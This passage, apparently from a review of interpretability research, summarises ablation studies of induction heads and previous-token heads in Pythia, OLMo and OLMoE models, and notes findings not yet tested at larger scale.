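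The account of induction heads has held up much better. Xu found that removing three or four induction heads nearly eliminated induction in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads had the same effect, as expected if these heads supply the information that induction heads match. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits, previous-token heads were overrepresented in the core at all five model sizes. Heads with the standard induction pattern were also overrepresented there in every model above 70M parameters.

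The number of heads involved varies between models, however. Pythia 410M started at 3.7% on Xu's test. Removing three heads reduced this to 0.85%, and reaching zero required removing 11. A researcher who stopped after two or three heads, the number found in a toy model, would have concluded that induction was only part of the mechanism.

Other results have not yet had such a test. Ye leaves open whether the division between bloats and heroes (components that matter more than their gradients suggest) exists in pretrained models. Sharma and colleagues haven't tested their result in larger models either, and they suspect that tasks that combine several variables would depend less on a single attention link than bracket matching does.
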